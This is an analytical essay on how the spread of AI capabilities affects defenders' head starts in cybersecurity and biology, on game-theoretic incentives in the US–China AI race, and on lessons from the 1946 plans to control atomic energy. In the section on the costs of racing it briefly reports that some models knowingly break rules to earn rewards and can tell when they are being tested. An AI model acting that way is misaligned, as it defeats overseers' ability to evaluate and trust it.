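If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos, the head start was shorter than Anthropic predicted. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began. On September 8, Anthropic's record listed only 202 flaws as fixed. An attacker with GLM-5.3 would still have had to find the unfixed flaws, and nobody has shown that it can find everything Mythos can.

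Glasswing is still good evidence that a lead can help. Microsoft and Google could search their own code with Mythos before criminals had anything like it, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Companies can also fix their own code much faster than volunteers can fix theirs. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, and only about 200 organizations had joined Glasswing by June.

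### The race to patch PHP

The PHP flaws of October 2026 gave defenders a head start too, but very few could use it. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in the language in 2024 but didn't know how to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first of two critical flaws with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

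*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies involved almost succeeded in keeping the flaws secret until a fix was ready. But on October 20, a post about the flaws leaked on the forum Hacker News. British and European cyber agencies advised organizations to take affected systems offline, and PHP released an emergency fix the next day.

Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws before the fix was released. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to its decoy servers to about 16 hours before the fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts as early as October 17, four days before the fix. Both dates can be right, because different observers watch different servers. The researchers who found the flaws had about two months to prepare, but owners of ordinary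 websites had to wait for a fix that arrived after the first attacks.

The danger was real, since a researcher took about 19 hours to break into a vulnerable server that someone had baited with $2,000 in bitcoin (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the fix came out, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of successful attacks, and Whittaker thinks defenders largely averted one. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to know, because quick repairs and an exaggerated danger would both have left few victims.

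OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Defenders benefited because someone looked for the flaws before criminals did, which did not require any country to have an exclusive model. Website operators then had to install the fix, and many of their servers used versions of PHP too old to receive regular updates.

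Keeping software flaws secret may protect people less in future. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 has already done something similar with Mozilla's published fixes for Firefox. Madhavapeddy proposes writing and releasing fixes faster.

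The balance between attack and defense in software could still shift toward defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed, but programmers can copy a repair to millions of machines with little extra work and check new code for flaws before anyone uses it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer eventually. It is more worried about the years before that, when people can find flaws quickly but repair them slowly.

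### Why biology is harder

Defenders can copy a software fix, but they have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. Amodei expects this to take years, based on Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines. If defenders need two years on average, Commey's formula gives them an 18% chance of finishing first with a six-month head start. Even if the developer never published the model, the defenders' chance would be only 34%.

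These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they use Commey's rate for obtaining a model, and a biological weapon takes more than a model. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. It is uncertain how much of what the group lacked a model could provide. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that several leading laboratories have added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

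A head start is also worth more if defenders can use it before they know which virus they will face. They can stockpile protective equipment, watch for unusual outbreaks, and work on drugs that act against many viruses. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request. These measures don't depend on having a better model than the attacker's.

### Toner's case for using the time to adapt

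Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists all of these measures as examples of how to use what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. For cybersecurity, her examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, building new AI capabilities into common defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

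Toner is responding to people who want to prevent dangerous models from spreading at all. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks an indefinite ban on access would fail and do great damage to freedom. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments could begin by guarding a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the compute needed for a given AI capability falls, governments would similarly have to monitor more and more people.

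She does support limited delays. Keeping new frontier models private for a time lengthens the buffer, as does predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner. A national lead can help with both if the leading companies test their models carefully and share what they find.

Some people argue that a country with the best AI can always defend itself against older models, so it has little to fear from those that have already spread. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. But Glasswing shows that although a better model can find flaws and even write repairs, people still have to check and install them. A government could help by paying for more maintainers and helping small organizations update their systems, whether or not its companies were ahead.

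Toner says adaptation may not be enough. The buffer may be too short, or someone may discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI progress is very fast, several new threats could arrive at once, and she says she wouldn't like humanity's chances. She wrote in 2025, when the best open models were six to ten months behind in hacking. With a lag of about six months and Commey's rate for adversaries, an organization that takes a year to strengthen its defenses has about a one in three chance of finishing in time.

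## How dispersal changes the incentive to race

A country that races for a lead spends money and takes on more danger. Its government may accept this if most of the gains go to whoever is first. If everyone else soon has the same capabilities, the country gains less for the same spending and danger. Dispersal therefore seems to weaken the case for racing, but it also narrows leads and brings in more competitors, which can make a race more dangerous.

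### What racing costs

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. On the danger of being overtaken, they point out that at most one country can win and that it might not be the United States.

War could come about in several ways. A race speeds up the automation of armies, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state losing ground might even let machines decide on nuclear launches, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and expect to win. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack a rival's data centers to stop its AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear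 power is extremely risky. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Losing control of AI would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else. Developers train AI by rewarding results, which doesn't tell them what goals the system has learned. Some models already knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and many can tell when someone is testing them. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so a race draws time and people away from safety research. It also makes the two countries less willing to share that research.

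*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing also makes the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would let its first owner defeat a nuclear power, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project by force. China might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how advanced the project was, or expected to win. In the first case, it wouldn't be racing either. In the second, the project would have to stay secret, and data centers of that size are hard to hide. In the third, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Even a successful American project would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home.

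Katzke and Futerman also think that only a sudden jump in ability could bring such an advantage, because other countries would share in gradual gains. A sudden jump would also give developers the least time to learn to control the system. So dispersal rules out the slower, safer path to dominance and leaves the most dangerous one. This is a good argument against racing for dominance but a weaker one against seeking a modest lead, which can still give defenders a few months to repair their software.

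### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between teams building AI affects safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *q*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *q*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

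Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *q* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *q* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *q*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

*q*(1 − *e*) ≥ *q* − Δ, or *q* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

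Dispersal affects both parts of this fraction. It shortens the lead, which reduces safety. But it also makes losing less bad, because the loser soon has much the same AI, so *e* should fall. If Δ and *e* both halve, safety stays the same. The worst case is that leads shorten but governments fear losing as much as before.

More teams usually make disaster more likely. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of *q* = μ/(*en*), where μ is the highest possible capability, *e* is how much the teams mind losing, and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

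### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who defend racing often say they would like to stop, but that someone worse would then build the technology. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the AI race this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND.

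In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Each does best by doing what the other does, so they may both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, and they will cooperate if they trust each other enough. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence.

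Alvin Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, also thinks the stag hunt fits better. He objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes a single round without communication, whereas the United States and China watch each other for years. He says the best strategy in a repeated game is to cooperate first and then copy the other side's last move. That strategy often works well, but no strategy is best against every opponent. It also fails if one round could decide everything, because the loser could never retaliate. Graylin concedes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model for national security, and applies the stag hunt to commerce.

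Graylin's game also differs slightly from Katzke and Futerman's. In his stag hunt, the stag is superintelligence, which he wants the two countries to pursue together later, whereas for Katzke and Futerman, cooperation means not building it. Which game the two countries are in depends on how much a state gains by racing alone.

### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *s* be the share of the prize that stays exclusive to the winner, and let the whole prize be worth 10. A state that races alone takes 10*s* from the other. Each state that races also adds danger, which lowers both states' payoffs by 2. If both race, their exclusive gains cancel out and each ends up with −4. If neither races, each gets 4 from slower and safer progress. The table shows one state's payoff.

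| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains itself | 4 | −10*s* − 2 |
| This state races | 10*s* − 2 | −4 |

If the other state restrains itself, racing is better when 10*s* − 2 is more than 4, or *s* is above 0.6. If the other state races, racing is better when −4 is more than −10*s* − 2, or *s* is above 0.2. So when *s* is above 0.6, racing is better whatever the other state does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *s* is between 0.2 and 0.6, each state does best to match the other, as in a stag hunt. When *s* is below 0.2, restraint is better whatever the other state does.

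In the middle range, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than 2.5*s* − 0.5.

| Exclusive share *s* | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for being left behind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | −10 | Race |
| 0.5 | 3 | −7 | Restrain if more than 75% sure of the other |
| 0.3 | 1 | −5 | Restrain if more than 25% sure of the other |
| 0.1 | −1 | −3 | Restrain |

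Dispersal lowers the share *s*. If *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, trust can work where it could not before, and a further fall to 0.3 greatly reduces the trust needed. Graylin is therefore right for part of the range. The real value of *s* depends on how much a short lead is worth. The evidence suggests that *s* is low for the models themselves and higher for chips, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI research sped up enormously.

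*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose two equally capable states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything, the formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does, provided that a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner's advantage is half as large, a catastrophe only has to be 0.3 times as bad. For a state to pause while the other races, a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad in the first case and 3.9 times as bad in the second.

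Dispersal can also make racing more harmful to the states that race, because criminals eventually get many of the capabilities that a race produces. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the worked example, if each state that races lowers both states' payoffs by 4 instead of 2, the two thresholds rise from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.8, so restraint makes sense even when more of the prize is exclusive.

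### More players

The example has only two players, as does the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too. If they keep racing while Washington and Beijing hold back, the two governments gain less from restraint. Suppose joint restraint is then worth 1 to each government instead of 4. Racing alone then has a higher payoff than joint restraint whenever *s* is above 0.3, so the range in which trust can work shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.3.

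The two governments could therefore still be in a prisoner's dilemma after dispersal. This would happen if, for example, dispersal lowered *s* from 0.7 to 0.4 but also lowered the value of joint restraint from 4 to 1.

How much this happens depends on what the other players can do. Criminals who misuse downloaded models aren't competing to build the next model. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model today. Nearly all the companies that can are American or Chinese, so the two governments could still slow progress at the frontier considerably.

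### Companies and their prize

The companies would also have reasons to race even if neither government wanted them to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. Each decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, while the others bear much of the added danger. In Gan's main scenario, the three use half their compute this way and take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

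Dispersal again has opposite effects, reducing research when it makes a head start less valuable and increasing it when it adds competitors. If a head start matters half as much for winning the prize, the companies use only 8% of their compute for this research and take 29 months. If every company immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals also benefit from what they publish. Adding a fourth company raises research to 95% of compute, the most the model allows.

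In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed and expects that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. One company acting alone would also achieve much less than a rule binding all of them. So if the two governments agreed to hold back, they would have to restrain their companies as well as their own projects.

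### Acting on beliefs

Governments can't observe *s*, so they act on their estimates of it. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a value close to 1. If Washington believes *s* is 0.8 and Beijing believes it is 0.4, Washington races whatever Beijing does, Beijing matches it, and each gets a payoff of −4. One government overestimating the prize is therefore enough to start a race.

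This may explain how the United States could provoke China into racing. A government that puts *s* below 0.2 has no reason to race even when its rival does, which roughly fits the view that China's leaders mainly want AI to be useful. If American officials keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials may come to believe it. Once their estimate of *s* passes 0.2, their best response to an American race is to race too.

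Being behind may also make people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were drawn to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up, even at substantial risk to themselves. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and what had happened earlier in it. This is a reason to doubt that a large American lead would make China more careful, though governments may not behave like participants in an experiment.

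### When slowing the leader slows everyone

Many people oppose an American slowdown because China would keep going. But if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American ones, they would have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's speed into its own research, *a*, and copying, which closes a fraction δ of the gap *G* each month:

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

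As the follower gets closer, *G* shrinks and so does the benefit of copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. The table applies this formula to a follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace, assuming the follower's own research continues at the same speed.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a leader that stops | What happens if the leader slows to half speed |
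|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | The follower overtakes after 12 months |
| 50% | 8 months | The follower draws almost level and slows to half speed |
| 80% | 12 months | The follower slows to half speed and stays behind |
| 94% | 18 months | The follower slows to half speed and stays behind |

Slowing the leader therefore slows everyone, as long as the leader still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In the 80% case, the leader could slow to a fifth of its normal speed without being overtaken, although its lead would shrink and leave less room for a later pause. So people who say China owes most of its progress to copying American models have less reason than others to fear an American slowdown.

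Gan's main scenario assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, which puts it close to the 80% case, but nobody has measured the real share. Moonshot and Zhipu reportedly had trouble with distillation in November, which suggests that the share is well above zero. In this argument, the "leader" has to mean all the companies at the frontier, because if only Anthropic slowed down, followers would copy another company.

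The argument also fails if the follower has enough compute to do well without copying. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Some rules that slow the leader late in the process raise the overall risk by letting the follower catch up when models are most dangerous.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches the final level of capability. Still, they show that a leader whom others copy can reduce the risk a good deal by pausing alone for a limited time.

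### Keeping pace and sprinting

The best reply from people who want to race is that a country can lose even if nobody can win. A rival with much better AI for six months could break into military networks or win a limited war, and the other side might never recover its losses. The worked example supports this reply, since with *s* at 0.4, a state whose rival races gets −6 if it holds back and −4 if it races too.

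This justifies keeping pace with a rival that is racing. A government can reasonably pay for good models, chips and defenses, watch its rival, and prepare to speed up if it has to. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States. It proposes making the country more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and it says explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race.

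It doesn't justify a sprint for dominance. With *s* at 0.4, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 2, when it could get 4 by holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is just as good a reason to cooperate, because an agreement could also prevent that advantage. Katzke and Futerman give an example where the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control would then build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, that government would do better to hold back.

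The danger of falling behind also doesn't justify giving up safety rules to gain a little speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that doing so gives up lasting protection for a short-lived lead, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A gap in test scores is a poor measure of strategic advantage. A country could also renew its lead, but it would have to keep cutting safety to do so, and its rival could do the same.

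A stronger argument for getting ahead is that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because in it a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that its government would then choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is committed to doing so.

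In practice it may be hard to tell keeping pace from sprinting. If the United States and China each insist on a margin of safety, such as a six-month lead, they will race even though neither wants to dominate, because they can't both be ahead. They can both aim to be level. The United States, which is in front, could then slow down somewhat without falling behind, while China would have to speed up to catch up.

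## Treating the danger as humanity's instead of a nation's

A government deciding whether to race usually asks what would be best for its own country. Treating the danger as humanity's could mean asking what would be best for everyone. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) outlines such a policy for dangers that could end civilization. The policy would protect humankind instead of a single state, rely on mutual restraint and resilience, and take future generations into account. States would still carry out much of it, alongside global institutions.

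Treating the danger as humanity's changes which threats count. If a gang used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals in Brazil, people would suffer even though American and Chinese national security would hardly be affected. A Chinese company overtaking OpenAI would be a loss for the United States but might not be one for humanity.

Treating the danger as humanity's also changes who counts as an ally. An engineer in Shanghai who repairs software used worldwide is on the same side as the hospitals that run it. An American company that publishes a model able to help make a pathogen is part of the danger, even if the model puts the United States further ahead.

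This view also changes what counts as success. Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether the planes run on time and don't crash (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). By that standard, the US and China can both succeed or both fail in the same year.

### Why great powers seldom manage it

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a matter of survival and persuade an audience to accept urgent measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the standard account to a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver added "macrosecuritisation", the same process on a scale larger than the state. The group to be protected can be smaller than humanity. During the Cold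 War it was often "the free world", a phrase Leopold Aschenbrenner also uses in his case for an American lead in AI.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, studied why states so often fail to act together against threats to everyone. His cases were atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his dissertation summary. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears thought they were less likely to agree when the balance of power was unstable, when influential groups at home gained from rivalry, and when leaders feared the other country more than the shared threat. All three conditions fit the United States and China fairly well. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) similarly conclude that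 no attempt to have nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all of humanity has succeeded so far.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. According to Rendall's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about how dangerous the bomb was, and by the time they agreed, governments had come to depend on it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence fails, the war would be much worse. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and 63% over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to other countries and to people not yet born. Rendall thinks AI could follow the same pattern, with each new model bringing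 large profits at what looks like a small risk.

### The plans of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control began with a forecast that the bomb would spread. In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that only international agreements could bring security. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, within the time they had forecast.

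In March 1946, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer turned this idea into a detailed plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel from the authority. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

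Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no UN veto over the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

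Each government asked the other to take the largest risk first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret uranium reserves and its secret scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have seemed safe to Moscow.

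Many American officials also saw little need for a deal, because they expected the monopoly to last much longer than Bush and Conant did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary industry and good uranium. Secrecy left even the planners so poorly informed that one war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

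In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. By late 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

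Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because it had too many other reasons to fail. One of those reasons is a particular problem for AI. A leader who expects to lose a monopoly soon has a motive to trade it away, but a follower who expects to catch up soon has less reason to offer concessions in return. Stalin thought he could catch up. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so Beijing has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it in second place.

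The history is also somewhat encouraging. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a hard line, but in late 1945 he accepted international control of the bomb for a time after finding that it didn't help him in talks with the Soviets. The United States then formally proposed to give up its monopoly on the bomb, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier.

### Is AI easier to control than uranium?

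People often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the comparison, which doesn't consistently favor one side.

| | Atomic weapons in 1946 | AI in 2026 | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium, and huge plants to process it | Advanced chips, which very few companies can make | AI, when someone trains a new frontier model |
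| Making another one | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Atomic weapons |
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Atomic weapons |
| Civilian value | Uncertain and mostly in the future | Large and already spread through the economy | Atomic weapons |
| Proof of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Many cyberattacks but no catastrophe | Atomic weapons |
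| Who could misuse it | Large states | States, companies and criminals | Atomic weapons, though criminals give governments a common enemy |

Chips are the best reason for optimism. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. The paper assumes, however, that progress will keep depending heavily on compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed less compute than outsiders thought makes that assumption less certain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. That is true of a published model, which people can copy without buying more chips.

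RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that governments had to negotiate it. This answers the common objection that nuclear technology has a clear line while AI doesn't. The 1946 consultants hoped for a technical solution, which was to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that made it useless for bombs. They admitted that a skilled team could remove the material, and the idea never worked out. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data has a similar weakness, since further training can undo it.

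### How much concern for foreigners the argument needs

The idea that governments should treat the danger as humanity's has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, each government cares only about its own people but sees that they are safer if no one has certain capabilities. In the strong version, each government values a foreigner's life as much as a citizen's.

An invented example shows how much the danger to one nation differs from the danger to humanity. Suppose that publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 20 million people, spread evenly across the world's population. That is 20,000 deaths on average. About 4% of the world's people are American and 17% Chinese, so roughly 800 of those deaths would be American and 3,400 Chinese.

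| What a US government counts | Deaths it sees itself preventing |
|---|---|
| American lives, if only the United States blocks such a model | 800 |
| American lives, if China blocks an equally dangerous one in return | 1,600 |
| All lives equally, if only the United States blocks such a model | 20,000 |

A purely self-interested American government would therefore give up something to keep the model private, and twice as much in a deal with China. A government that valued everyone equally would give up 25 times the first amount, even without a deal. Self-interest may be reason enough to keep the model private if the danger is very large, but it may not be if the danger is smaller or falls mostly on other countries. Criminals with last year's model will probably do the most harm where hospitals and local governments run old software and can't afford security staff, and many of those places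 are outside the United States and China.

The argument from spread needs only the weak version. Because capabilities cross borders and a lead doesn't stop misuse, Washington has a selfish reason to care what Moonshot publishes, and Beijing has one to care about Amazon's models. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a policy that ends in catastrophe also fails at national security because the nation doesn't survive.

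The weak version has worked before. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which kept the bomb from most other countries while letting the two powers keep theirs. Both also supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, after which neither had to vaccinate its own people against the disease. They did these things during the Cold War, without trusting each other much or agreeing to put humanity first.

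But self-interest justifies less than people who speak of humanity usually want. Intelligence agencies exploit software flaws themselves, so governments may agree to keep the best hacking models from criminals while building their own. Biological weapons are a better candidate for a complete ban, since a government can't easily aim an epidemic at one country. The weak version also gives present-day leaders little reason to protect future generations, a complaint Rendall made about nuclear deterrence.

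The usual objection to the strong version is that a government should put its citizens first because they choose it and pay for it. Most people accept this to some degree. It is a good reason for a government to spend more on its own hospitals than on foreign ones, but a weaker reason to let its companies impose a risk on foreigners that it would not let foreign companies impose on its citizens.

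### Different political systems

The most serious objection to putting humanity first is Dario Amodei's fear that authoritarian states could gain a permanent advantage. Humanity has no government, so states would have to make any agreement, and it would protect the rulers who sign it as well as their people. If AI let a dictatorship watch everyone and never lose power, avoiding a pandemic or a war would do little to make up for that. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but they add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

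One reply to Amodei is that authoritarian rule is an internal matter, so other countries should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. Amodei accepts that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. A hostile policy could also provoke the aggression it is meant to prevent. Each government arms for its own safety, the other can't tell defense from preparation for attack, and both end up less safe. International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma.

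The warning about the security dilemma is sound, but the rest of the reply is convincing only from a national point of view. If foreigners count equally, the repression of 1.4 billion people is an enormous harm. A government's past caution is also not a reliable guide to what it would do with overwhelming power. The strong version therefore gives Amodei's fear more weight, but applies the same concern to abuses of power by the US government.

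The weak version mostly avoids the dispute. Two governments can keep a pathogen-making model off the internet while disagreeing completely about free speech and elections. They would still compete over military AI, and Amodei's case for an American lead there would be as strong as before.

### Whose interest "humanity" serves

People who claim to speak for humanity may be speaking for themselves. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends asking who is to be secure, from what, and by whose action, because a danger called "global" rarely affects everyone equally. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask Sears whether such a policy means safeguarding humanity or globalizing power. In 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

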